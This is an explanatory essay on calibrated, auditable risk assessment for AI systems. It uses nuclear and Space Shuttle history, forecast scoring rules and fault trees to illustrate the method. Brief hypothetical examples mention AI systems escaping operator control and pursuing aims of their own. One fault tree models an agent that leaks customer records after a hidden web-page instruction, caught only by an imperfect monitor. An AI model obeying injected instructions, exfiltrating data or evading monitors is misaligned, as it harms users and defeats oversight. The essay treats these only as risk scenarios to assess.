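# Calibrated and auditable risk assessment for AI systems under deep uncertainty

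## What does an AI risk assessment try to establish, and why is the uncertainty deep?

Assessing the risk of an AI system means identifying how it could cause harm and judging how likely and how severe that harm is. This section considers general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. The severe harms they could cause include a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, help with a biological weapon, and a system that its operators can no longer control. Many of these harms have never happened, so assessors have few accident statistics and have to reason from tests, analogies and expert opinion.

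A risk assessment helps a company that has finished training a model decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. The company's own staff usually do most of the assessment because they have the fullest access to the model, and its managers are the first to use the findings. The company may also publish a risk report that states its assessment and the grounds for it. Outside evaluators test models as well, and governments increasingly expect to see the reasoning. The EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call for assessments of severe risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that all three leave the method largely undefined. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods, but the field has not agreed on what those are.

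In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch one possible division of labour. Developers build a risk model, which sets out explicitly the steps from a source of danger to a harm and attaches a likelihood or size to each step. Independent experts audit the model, and a regulator compares its output with a limit on tolerable risk. The paper leaves policymakers to decide where that limit should be.

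### The definition of risk

Much of this literature starts from a definition that nuclear safety analysts worked out decades before the technology existed. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a table. Each row holds a scenario s, its probability p and a measure x of the damage, and the whole table is the risk:

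R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, i = 1, 2, ..., N

For a language model, one row (with invented figures) might list a scenario in which criminals use the model to break into a hospital network, a 2% probability that this happens in the first year after release, and consequences of twenty deaths and $300 million in losses.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand of risk as probability times consequence. A 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths and the certainty of ten deaths have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They preferred to order the scenarios by severity and draw a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk through the probability distribution of outcomes, and contrasts this with qualitative assessments that end in an adjective such as "small".

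The table omits whatever nobody has thought of. Critics made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US analysis of nuclear accidents, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded it. They proposed adding a row labelled "other" with its own probability. The fact that nothing in that row has happened yet is evidence about its probability, and this evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. Suppose that unforeseen disasters strike some technology once in ten years on average. Three years without one would have a probability of about 74%, so they would be weak evidence against that rate, while thirty such years would have a probability of about 5%. Operators of similar reactors can pool decades of experience, but a new AI model has almost no operating history, and its developer may replace it before it gathers much.

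Even a complete table would not settle the decision. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept a risk for its benefits, and even a small risk is not worth taking if a safer option offers the same benefit. For a company with a finished model, an assessment of full release is therefore of limited use unless the company also assesses alternatives, such as release to vetted customers only, in the same way.

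### Capability and risk

Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, and crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one. In their notation, a hazard is the table without the probability column.

An AI model's capability, such as its skill at finding flaws in software, is a potential source of harm and only one part of the risk. Touzet and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both stress this distinction because public estimates of AI risk consist largely of capability scores. A score of 80% on a hacking test measures neither the likelihood nor the amount of harm. To estimate the risk from the score, an assessor has to know who would use the model for an attack, whether a lack of skill was what held them back before, which targets they would choose, and how well those targets can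 defend themselves. *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2025) borrows a scheme from disaster planning that separates these factors into the hazard, the exposure of people and assets to it, and their vulnerability. Planners can't prevent an earthquake, but they can reduce exposure by keeping people out of the danger zone and reduce vulnerability by strengthening buildings. A recommendation algorithm on a large platform may be a mild hazard and still a high risk because so many people use it.

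A change in a capability test score can overstate or understate the change in risk. A jump from 60% to 80% may add no risk if attackers already had better tools, while a small gain may add a lot if it helps amateurs complete the one step that used to stop them. Capability tests can still help rule out scenarios. If a model cannot perform an essential step, and the testers tried hard enough to get it to, assessors can remove the scenarios that depend on that step from the table.

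### Chance and ignorance

Analysts divide the uncertainty in such a table into aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of wind on a building. Gusts vary no matter how much data an engineer collects, but the engineer's statistics about them come from a limited record and would improve with a longer one.

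They go on to a small calculation. A structure has a strength with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. It carries a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. Both follow a normal distribution, and the structure fails when the load exceeds the strength. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of failure is

Φ(−(50 − 20) / √(10² + 4²)) ≈ 0.0027

or about 1 in 370. This figure covers chance variation only, and it presumes that the engineer knows all four inputs exactly. If the mean strength is really 45, the same formula gives about 1 in 100. If it is 55, the answer is about 1 in 1,700. An engineer who is unsure of the mean has a spread of failure probabilities, and quoting 0.0027 alone would hide it.

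Kaplan and Garrick gave the two ideas separate names. A frequency is how often something would happen over many repetitions, and a probability is a degree of belief, which can be about a frequency. An analyst can then report 90% confidence that damage of a given size occurs no more than once in a thousand years.

Whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatory depends partly on who is assessing it. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call it epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. An outside reviewer may therefore treat whether users will turn a model to fraud next month as a matter of chance, while a developer that can study its usage records may treat it as a gap in knowledge. Touzet and colleagues judge that ignorance makes up most of the uncertainty about advanced AI. The technology has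 a short history, outside researchers often lack access, and even developers cannot infer a system's behaviour from its internal structure. Accounting for ignorance is laborious. In earthquake science, a US expert committee told analysts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty and display the epistemic part in full. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies review of the committee's method, estimated that much if not most of the effort in an analysis would then go into handling uncertainty.

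### Deep uncertainty

Ordinary statistical uncertainty is shallow, because everyone accepts the model and more data of the same sort narrows the error. For example, an engineer who does not know the mean strength of a type of steel beam can find out by breaking more beams.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He called everything else "uncertainty". He thought it usually arises because the situation is "in a high degree unique", so nobody can form such a group. A fire insurer can draw on thousands of similar houses, but someone assessing the first AI model with some new ability has no similar models to compare it with.

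Anyone can state a probability for an unprecedented event. Kaplan and Garrick consider probability the proper tool when data are scarce, and even Knight observed that people express their opinions as odds and act on them. The open question is how tightly the evidence constrains that probability. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same assessment, which looks too strong for AI. Two careful analysts can start from different assumptions about how attackers work, read the same test results, and reach probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, without either having made a mistake in reasoning.

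*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. AI provokes disagreement about all three. Experts dispute whether a system could come to pursue aims of its own, and so whether a risk assessment should include that scenario at all. People who accept a scenario differ over its likelihood. They also differ over how much danger a society should accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research. Testing may narrow the disagreement about likelihood, but it cannot settle how much danger those benefits justify.

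In *Defining uncertainty*, Walker and colleagues (2003) found no shared terms or agreed typology for uncertainty, and offered a framework to supply them. Writers in this tradition now grade uncertainty on a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance. At intermediate levels, analysts can still attach probabilities to outcomes. At higher levels, they can only list a few plausible futures. Under deep uncertainty, there are too many plausible futures to list, or analysts know only that they do not know what could happen.

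Classifying uncertainty as deep affects what a decision-maker should do. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy optimised for a best guess may fail when events differ from that guess. For example, a company that designs its safeguards around the most likely attack may have no protection against others. Because of the same concern, some analysts replace the single probability with a range, or with separate figures for belief (the weight of evidence for a claim) and plausibility (the total weight minus the weight of evidence against the claim).

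### What makes AI hard to assess

Engineers can assess reactors and power grids part by part, even though these systems can also surprise their operators. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how an analyst assesses a grid by drawing its generators, lines and transformers, working out how they connect, and combining their failure rates. A neural network has no comparable list of parts, so an analyst has no component failure rates to combine. Its behaviour arises from billions of numerical values fitted to data during training, and researchers can explain only a little of how those values produce a given answer.

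The uses are as hard to list as the parts, because people can apply a general-purpose model to tasks its makers never had in mind. The list of scenarios therefore stays incomplete. Even when a misuse is foreseeable, its probability can be hard to estimate. Zanotti and colleagues note that anyone can predict that somebody will trick a code-writing model into producing malicious software, but that it is still unclear how to assign a probability to this before large-scale release.

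The system being assessed also keeps changing. Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and replace them. Jackson and colleagues warn that such improvements can suddenly shift the probabilities. Risk estimates for last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to this year's.

Harm also depends on how people react. Criminals, unlike natural hazards such as wind, look for ways around a safeguard, while their targets improve their defences, and both may use AI to do it. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an advanced system might pursue its objective in ways its designers never anticipated. They ask assessors for coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they think precise probabilities can't be estimated for harms with so little history.

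### Calibrated, auditable, defensible

People who ask for a good assessment under these conditions may want different things. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated assessor gives events a 10% probability, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, and others can score it once the outcomes are known.

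An assessment must also be auditable, meaning that someone who did not make it can trace and test each step from evidence to conclusion. Wisakanto and colleagues write that current assessments often leave critical assumptions undocumented, so nobody can verify the safety claims that rest on them. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside was perfectly safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. A reviewer without access to the developer's evidence could similarly judge a dangerous system safe.

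The people who sign an assessment also care about ex post defensibility, which is whether the assessment will withstand scrutiny after the outcome is known. An assessment can satisfy any one of these three demands and fail the other two, as the following invented cases show.

A forecaster at an evaluation firm has made four hundred predictions about AI incidents, and one in twenty of the events she put at 5% happened. In a one-line email, she gives a new model a 5% chance of contributing to a major fraud within a year. She keeps no notes. Her calibration is excellent, but a reviewer who wonders why she did not say 1% or 20% has nothing to examine. When the fraud occurs, neither she nor the company that relied on her can show what she knew or considered.

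Suppose a developer's safety team publishes a calculation of the risk of a cyberattack, with a source for every figure and a spreadsheet that anyone can rerun. The calculation assumes that attackers will need a year to get around the safeguards, based on a test of an older model. In the team's own later test, listed in an appendix, it took nine days. The report is auditable, since an outsider can find this discrepancy in an afternoon. But the team's estimates are poorly calibrated. Across its reports, events that it puts at 1% happen about one time in ten. If an attack happens, the record will count against the team because it proves that they had the better figure and left it out of the calculation.

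Another company convenes five respected specialists, gives them everything they ask for and adopts every safeguard they recommend. They meet in private, take no minutes and report that the risk is "low". A year later the model plays a part in a serious accident. An inquiry clears the company of blame because it consulted the right people, did at least as much as other careful firms and ignored no warnings. But nobody can reconstruct how the specialists reached their judgment, or score it, because "low" is not a frequency that can be compared with what happened.

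## Can a probability for an unprecedented event be calibrated?

If a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model causes a catastrophe, a year without one would not show whether the estimate was right, because such a year would be about as likely if the chance were 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Calibration compares a set of forecasts with how often the forecast events happen, so a single estimate is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

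An assessor could pool 1-in-1,000 estimates for different kinds of event, such as hacking, fraud and chemical attacks, and check whether about one in a thousand of those events happened. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, cite horse racing as a case where subjective judgement passes such a check. Handicappers and bettors set the odds by opinion, and over the long run the odds at the start of a race closely match the results. But handicappers and bettors see the results of thousands of races. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so any test of probability estimates for them has to be indirect.

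### Scoring forecasts

Calibrated forecasts are easy to make and can be useless. Suppose 6 of 20 possible incidents happen in a year. A forecaster who gave all 20 a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts do not help anyone decide which incidents to prepare for. They lack resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both. Write f for the forecast and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happened and o = 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference over N forecasts, and lower is better:

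BS = (1/N) Σ (f_i − o_i)²

Grouping together all the forecasts that gave the same probability splits the score into three parts:

BS = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − ō_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (ō_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here n_k is the number of forecasts at probability f_k, ō_k is the share of those events that happened, and ō is the share of all events that happened. The first term is the calibration error, and the second is resolution, which lowers the score. The last term depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions.

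The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and again lower is better. Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The table compares three invented forecasters on the same twenty incidents.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Incidents that happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
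|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all twenty | 6 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| B | 10% for ten, 50% for ten | 1 of 10, 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.51 |
| C | 1% for ten, 90% for ten | 1 of 10, 5 of 10 | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.254 | 0.84 |

C sorts the incidents exactly as well as B, but gives them such extreme probabilities that C scores worse than A, who did not sort them. More than a quarter of C's logarithmic score comes from the one incident that happened after C had given it a 1% probability.

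Neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score is much use for a rare catastrophe. Suppose one assessor puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 per year and another at 1 in a million. The second assessor scores very slightly better in every year without a catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, their Brier scores for that year are 0.998 and almost exactly 1, which hardly distinguishes them. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 13.8, which differ clearly, but this difference appears only after the catastrophe has happened.

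### How many quiet years it takes

If each trial has a probability p of disaster and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/1,000, this falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials, so it takes about 3,000 disaster-free trials to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n disaster-free trials rule out rates above 3/n at that confidence level.

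Choosing between two definite rates takes less evidence. The probability of a clean year is 0.999 if the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, and 0.99 if it is 1 in 100. About 330 clean system-years therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of 20, since (0.999/0.99)^330 ≈ 20. Someone who initially thought the higher rate twenty times as likely would then consider the two equally likely. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 by the same factor takes about 3,300 clean system-years.

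A failure is much more informative than a year without one. One disaster in the first year favours an annual rate of 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000 by a factor of 1,000. A single disaster can therefore discredit a very low estimate, but confirming such an estimate takes impractically long.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the probability stays the same. Neither assumption suits AI. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably work on the others. Ten million conversations without a failure before somebody publishes such a prompt are poor evidence about the failure rate afterward.

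The systems also keep changing. Suppose ten comparable models are in service and developers replace each of them every six months. Each generation accumulates five system-years, so reaching 330 system-years would take 66 generations, or 33 years, and the last models would have little in common with the first. An assessor who adds up all those years assumes that none of the changes affected the risk.

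Even a minor change to a system can substantially alter its risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes how NASA, following a directive, stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Space Shuttle's external fuel tank. Debris then hit the spacecraft more often, and NASA later estimated that the risk of losing the crew had risen by about 80%. Dozens of successful flights with the old foam could not have revealed this increase.

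### The reactor record

Nuclear analysts had a similar shortage of evidence in the 1970s, and the decades since offer a rare check on their estimates. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) put the risk of a core melt in a US commercial reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. It combined the failure rates of components using fault trees and event trees, which are branching diagrams of possible accidents. According to Lewis and colleagues, the largest commercial reactors had run for a total of only about 300 reactor-years by 1978. That much experience without a melt rules out rates above about 1 in 100 per year, so the study's estimate, which was 200 times lower, depended on its model.

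Lewis chaired the panel that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up in 1977 to review the study. The panel praised the method but could not determine whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. It was certain that the error bounds were too narrow, but could not say by how much. The study could not account for operators' improvisation during an accident, which biased its estimate upward. It also dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components at once, and underrating these failures biases an estimate downward. One panel member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

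The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, it said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Consultants were less critical in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. They thought the average estimate was probably twelve times too high, and at worst less than four times too low, but they too found the error bars too narrow, by a factor of 13.

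Two months after the NRC's disavowal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The NRC's historical note *The Reactor Safety Study* says the accident restored the study's reputation. The study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident, so its ranking of dangers was useful even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of the total risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's finding about leaks and operator error.

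Whether the later record supports the 1975 total depends on how one counts accidents. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the 1975 estimate. They add that only Fukushima arose from a kind of risk that analysts had already modelled. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor that the 1975 analysts had left out, and the operators' errors at Chernobyl were outside the scope of the risk analyses of the time. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five events, because three reactors melted at Fukushima. The next table shows how surprising each count would be if the true rate were 1 per 20,000 reactor-years, at which one would expect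 0.75 events.

| What counts | Events | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents from causes already modelled | 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 53% |
| Every accident, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Every melted reactor, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |

Counting only the modelled causes is a fair test of the analysts' arithmetic but not of the total, because people near a reactor suffer the same harm whether or not an analyst foresaw the cause. Counting five independent events errs in the other direction, since a single earthquake and tsunami caused three of them. The middle row seems the most reasonable, but its three events are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. After half a century, the data alone are not enough to determine whether the 1975 figure was roughly right or twelve times too low.

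The count also includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design, although the 1975 estimate was for American reactors. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years, and conclude that the original estimate was four to ten times too low. The tenfold figure is somewhat doubtful, because ending the count soon after an accident makes the rate look high.

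Other researchers are harsher about the industry's estimates as a whole. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concludes that the accident record rules out these estimates at a very high level of confidence, even if safety standards varied between regions and over time. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that the component-by-component method dramatically underestimates the risk. It also criticizes the International Atomic Energy Agency for not publishing a historical database of rated events. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) had to reconstruct the record from the literature. It estimates a 14% chance in five years of an accident at the top level of the international scale, and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above, but warns that the results depend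 on a fuzzy definition of an accident.

*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that the standard calculation of core damage frequency cannot represent the dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that test them, which is one reason to expect estimates that are too low. At Fukushima, for example, the earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

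### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he noted that working engineers put the risk of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

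Earlier rocket launches provided relevant experience. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that a rate just below 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it did carry one. Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

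*Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' rate and 0.025% at the managers' rate, so the accident favoured the engineers' rate by a factor of nearly 900. The 24 earlier successes could rule out only loss rates above about 1 in 9, so they had given little reason for confidence.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied NASA's later risk model to the earlier designs and found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights. Benjamin and colleagues give the resulting figure for the first flight as 1 in 12, while advance estimates had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 12 figure is a model estimate rather than an observed frequency, and the model's builders already knew what had destroyed *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003.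 If it is right, the first 24 crews were lucky, since the chance of 24 straight successes at that rate is only 12%. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They found that the actual risk before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time. From this and similar histories they derived a correction for new systems. A team that puts safety first, works under little time pressure and uses familiar technology should multiply its calculated risk by about two. A team that works with new technology under significant time pressure, and treats cost or schedule as at least as important as safety, should multiply it by about five. Under extreme pressure the multiplier could be as much as ten. AI developers racing their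 rivals to release a new kind of system would belong towards the upper end of this range, although most of the data come from rockets.

This correction is a crude form of calibration that uses the errors of past assessments to adjust a new one. But it assumes the unknown risk is proportional to the known risk, so an analyst who calculates a risk of one in a billion and applies the largest correction still arrives at one in 100 million.

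### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a result is hard to believe. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it gives a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The total is

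0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. This is eleven times the stated figure, and nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of error. If the report had stated one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Below a certain point, making the stated number smaller no longer makes any difference.

A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on it. An analysis may also rest on a bad theory, or on a model that omits something important. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because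 they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. One collider's safety analysis put this risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about thirty steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one. Critics found a flaw after the collider had run for five years. The analysts had treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but nobody could have been alive to observe an Earth that had not survived. The corrected analysis still found a negligible risk, below one in a trillion.

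*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's spoken estimate that the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error somewhere in the underlying physics is so much larger than this that the exponent is almost uninformative.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, errors can make a risk look too high as well as too low. But when an estimate is close to zero, almost any figure that replaced it would be higher. They also answer the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Finally, they apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning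 is wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion that they would correct to one in a million should still rise to about one in ten million.

The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the analysis is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. In the worked example, a value of 1 in 10 gives a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, while 1 in 100,000 leaves the total close to the original one in a million. The formula therefore cannot produce a calibrated number, but it does show that anyone who reports a tiny risk must argue that the world would probably be safe even if their analysis were wrong.

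A second, independent argument can reduce that burden. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot design a dangerous pathogen, and also that its safeguards would block any attempt. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both will fail in 1 of 10,000 cases, and the total in the example drops to about 1.1 in a million. But if both arguments depend on the same team's tests of the same model, they may well fail together.

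The correction matters less for larger estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Someone who already puts the risk at 10% need not worry much about a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. The formula matters more when a developer calls the risk from a particular model negligible.

### Evidence short of a catastrophe

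Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can validate a model of catastrophic risk without comparing it with the very outcomes it is meant to prevent. Assessors can still test the people who make the estimates and the separate steps in a scenario, and they can examine accidents that nearly happened.

An assessor can test her calibration by answering hundreds of related questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether criminals will use an AI model in a theft above a certain value. If she gives 400 events a 1% probability and 4 of them happen, her record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. A client then has some reason to trust her when she says 1%.

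Her record provides very little evidence about the accuracy of an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 questions to test. Questions that resolve quickly also tend to concern familiar events, and skill at forecasting data breaches may not carry over to engineered pandemics. The answers are not independent either, since a sudden advance in AI could make hundreds of her forecasts wrong at once.

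Scoring predictions for the intermediate steps tests something closer to the catastrophe itself. Suppose a cyberattack requires four steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Nobody could test that figure directly, but a few hundred trials of each step could show whether 10% is about right. Jackson and colleagues suggest using uplift studies, in which novices attempt a hacking task with unrestricted access to an AI model. They would compare the results with the estimates in the risk model before adding the results to it.

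Such tests can expose a bad input, but the total can still be wrong when every input is accurate. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. If success at the first step raises the chance of success at each later step to 50%, the attack succeeds once in 80 attempts. Testers would have to run the steps in sequence to discover this dependence. They also can't test a route to harm that nobody has thought of. Touzet and colleagues add that a system may behave differently outside the laboratory.

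A model that predicts disasters of every size can also be checked against the record of smaller, more common ones, as Ord and colleagues suggest. If a developer's model predicts 50 AI-assisted frauds a year above $1 million and investigators count 500, its prediction for billion-dollar frauds loses credibility too. An accurate prediction of the smaller frauds would be weaker evidence in favor of the billion-dollar prediction, because the largest losses may arise differently. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* reports that estimates for nuclear events costing over $1 billion were too low by a factor of about a hundred.

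Nuclear regulators also study near misses, which they call precursors. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, describes how analysts use a plant's risk model to judge the significance of actual events, such as the discovery of a broken emergency pump. Suppose an emergency that requires cooling occurs once in ten years, and the core melts only if two pumps both fail, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The annual risk of a melt is then 1 in 100,000. Inspectors later find that one pump has been broken for six months. The chance of a melt over those months was 0.05 (the chance of an emergency) × 0.01 (the chance that the other pump fails), or 1 in 2,000, which is a hundred times the normal figure for half a year.

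This calculation expresses a near miss as a measured loss of safety, which regulators can compare between plants to decide what to repair first. If inspectors keep finding failed pumps that the model treats as reliable, they know the model is too optimistic. But the figure of 1 in 2,000 comes from the model itself, so it is too low if the model omits a way for both pumps to fail together. An event on an unmodelled path may not register as a near miss.

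Near misses also contain less statistical information than one might expect from their number. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats the worst accidents as lesser incidents that escalated. Suppose a fleet records 100 such incidents in 1,000 system-years and none of them escalates. By the rule of thumb, the chance that an incident escalates is below 3%. Each system has an incident about once every ten years, so its annual risk of catastrophe is below 0.3%. But the rule gives the same limit for 1,000 system-years without a catastrophe, even if nobody recorded the incidents. Counting them lowers the limit only if analysts know something more about escalation, for example from testing the barrier that held. The paper's model takes this extra knowledge from engineers' judgement about the probability of a core melt, so its output depends partly on the kind of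 estimate that needed checking.

People can also read a near miss as evidence of either safety or danger. Before the *Challenger* accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam on a new bridge, he wrote, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. NASA did not understand why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so it had no grounds for expecting it to stop at a third.

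AI developers have less evidence to use because near misses in their field are poorly documented, as Jackson and colleagues report. Suppose a monitoring program stops an AI agent that is copying customer records. An analyst needs to know how often the monitor misses such behaviour and which other barriers were in place to judge how close the company came to a serious breach. If those facts aren't available, the developer can present the incident as proof that its safeguards work, as NASA's officials did with the eroded rings.

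## How is a risk estimate built from a causal model?

When there are too few past disasters to calculate a frequency, analysts estimate the probability of a disaster from its causes. They break it down into events they know more about, assign each a probability, and combine the probabilities according to how the events could lead to the disaster. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was its first large application. Several research groups have adapted it to AI.

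### Trees and networks

To estimate the risk that a company's AI agent leaks customer records in a given month, an analyst can draw a fault tree, which starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. The agent might start sending records out because an outsider hid an instruction in a web page (2%) or because it misread its task (1%). Either cause is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate, which gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. The records get out only if a monitoring program also misses the transfer (10%), so the analyst adds an AND gate, which multiplies the two figures and gives 0.3%. The tree also shows that protection matters most at the monitor, because a perfect monitor would prevent every leak, while removing one of the two causes would leave the other.

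An event tree runs forwards from a starting event. Suppose the agent has begun to send records. The monitor blocks the transfer in 90% of cases, and in half of the remaining cases staff notice in time to limit the damage. The branches end in no leak (90%), a small leak (5%) or a large one (5%).

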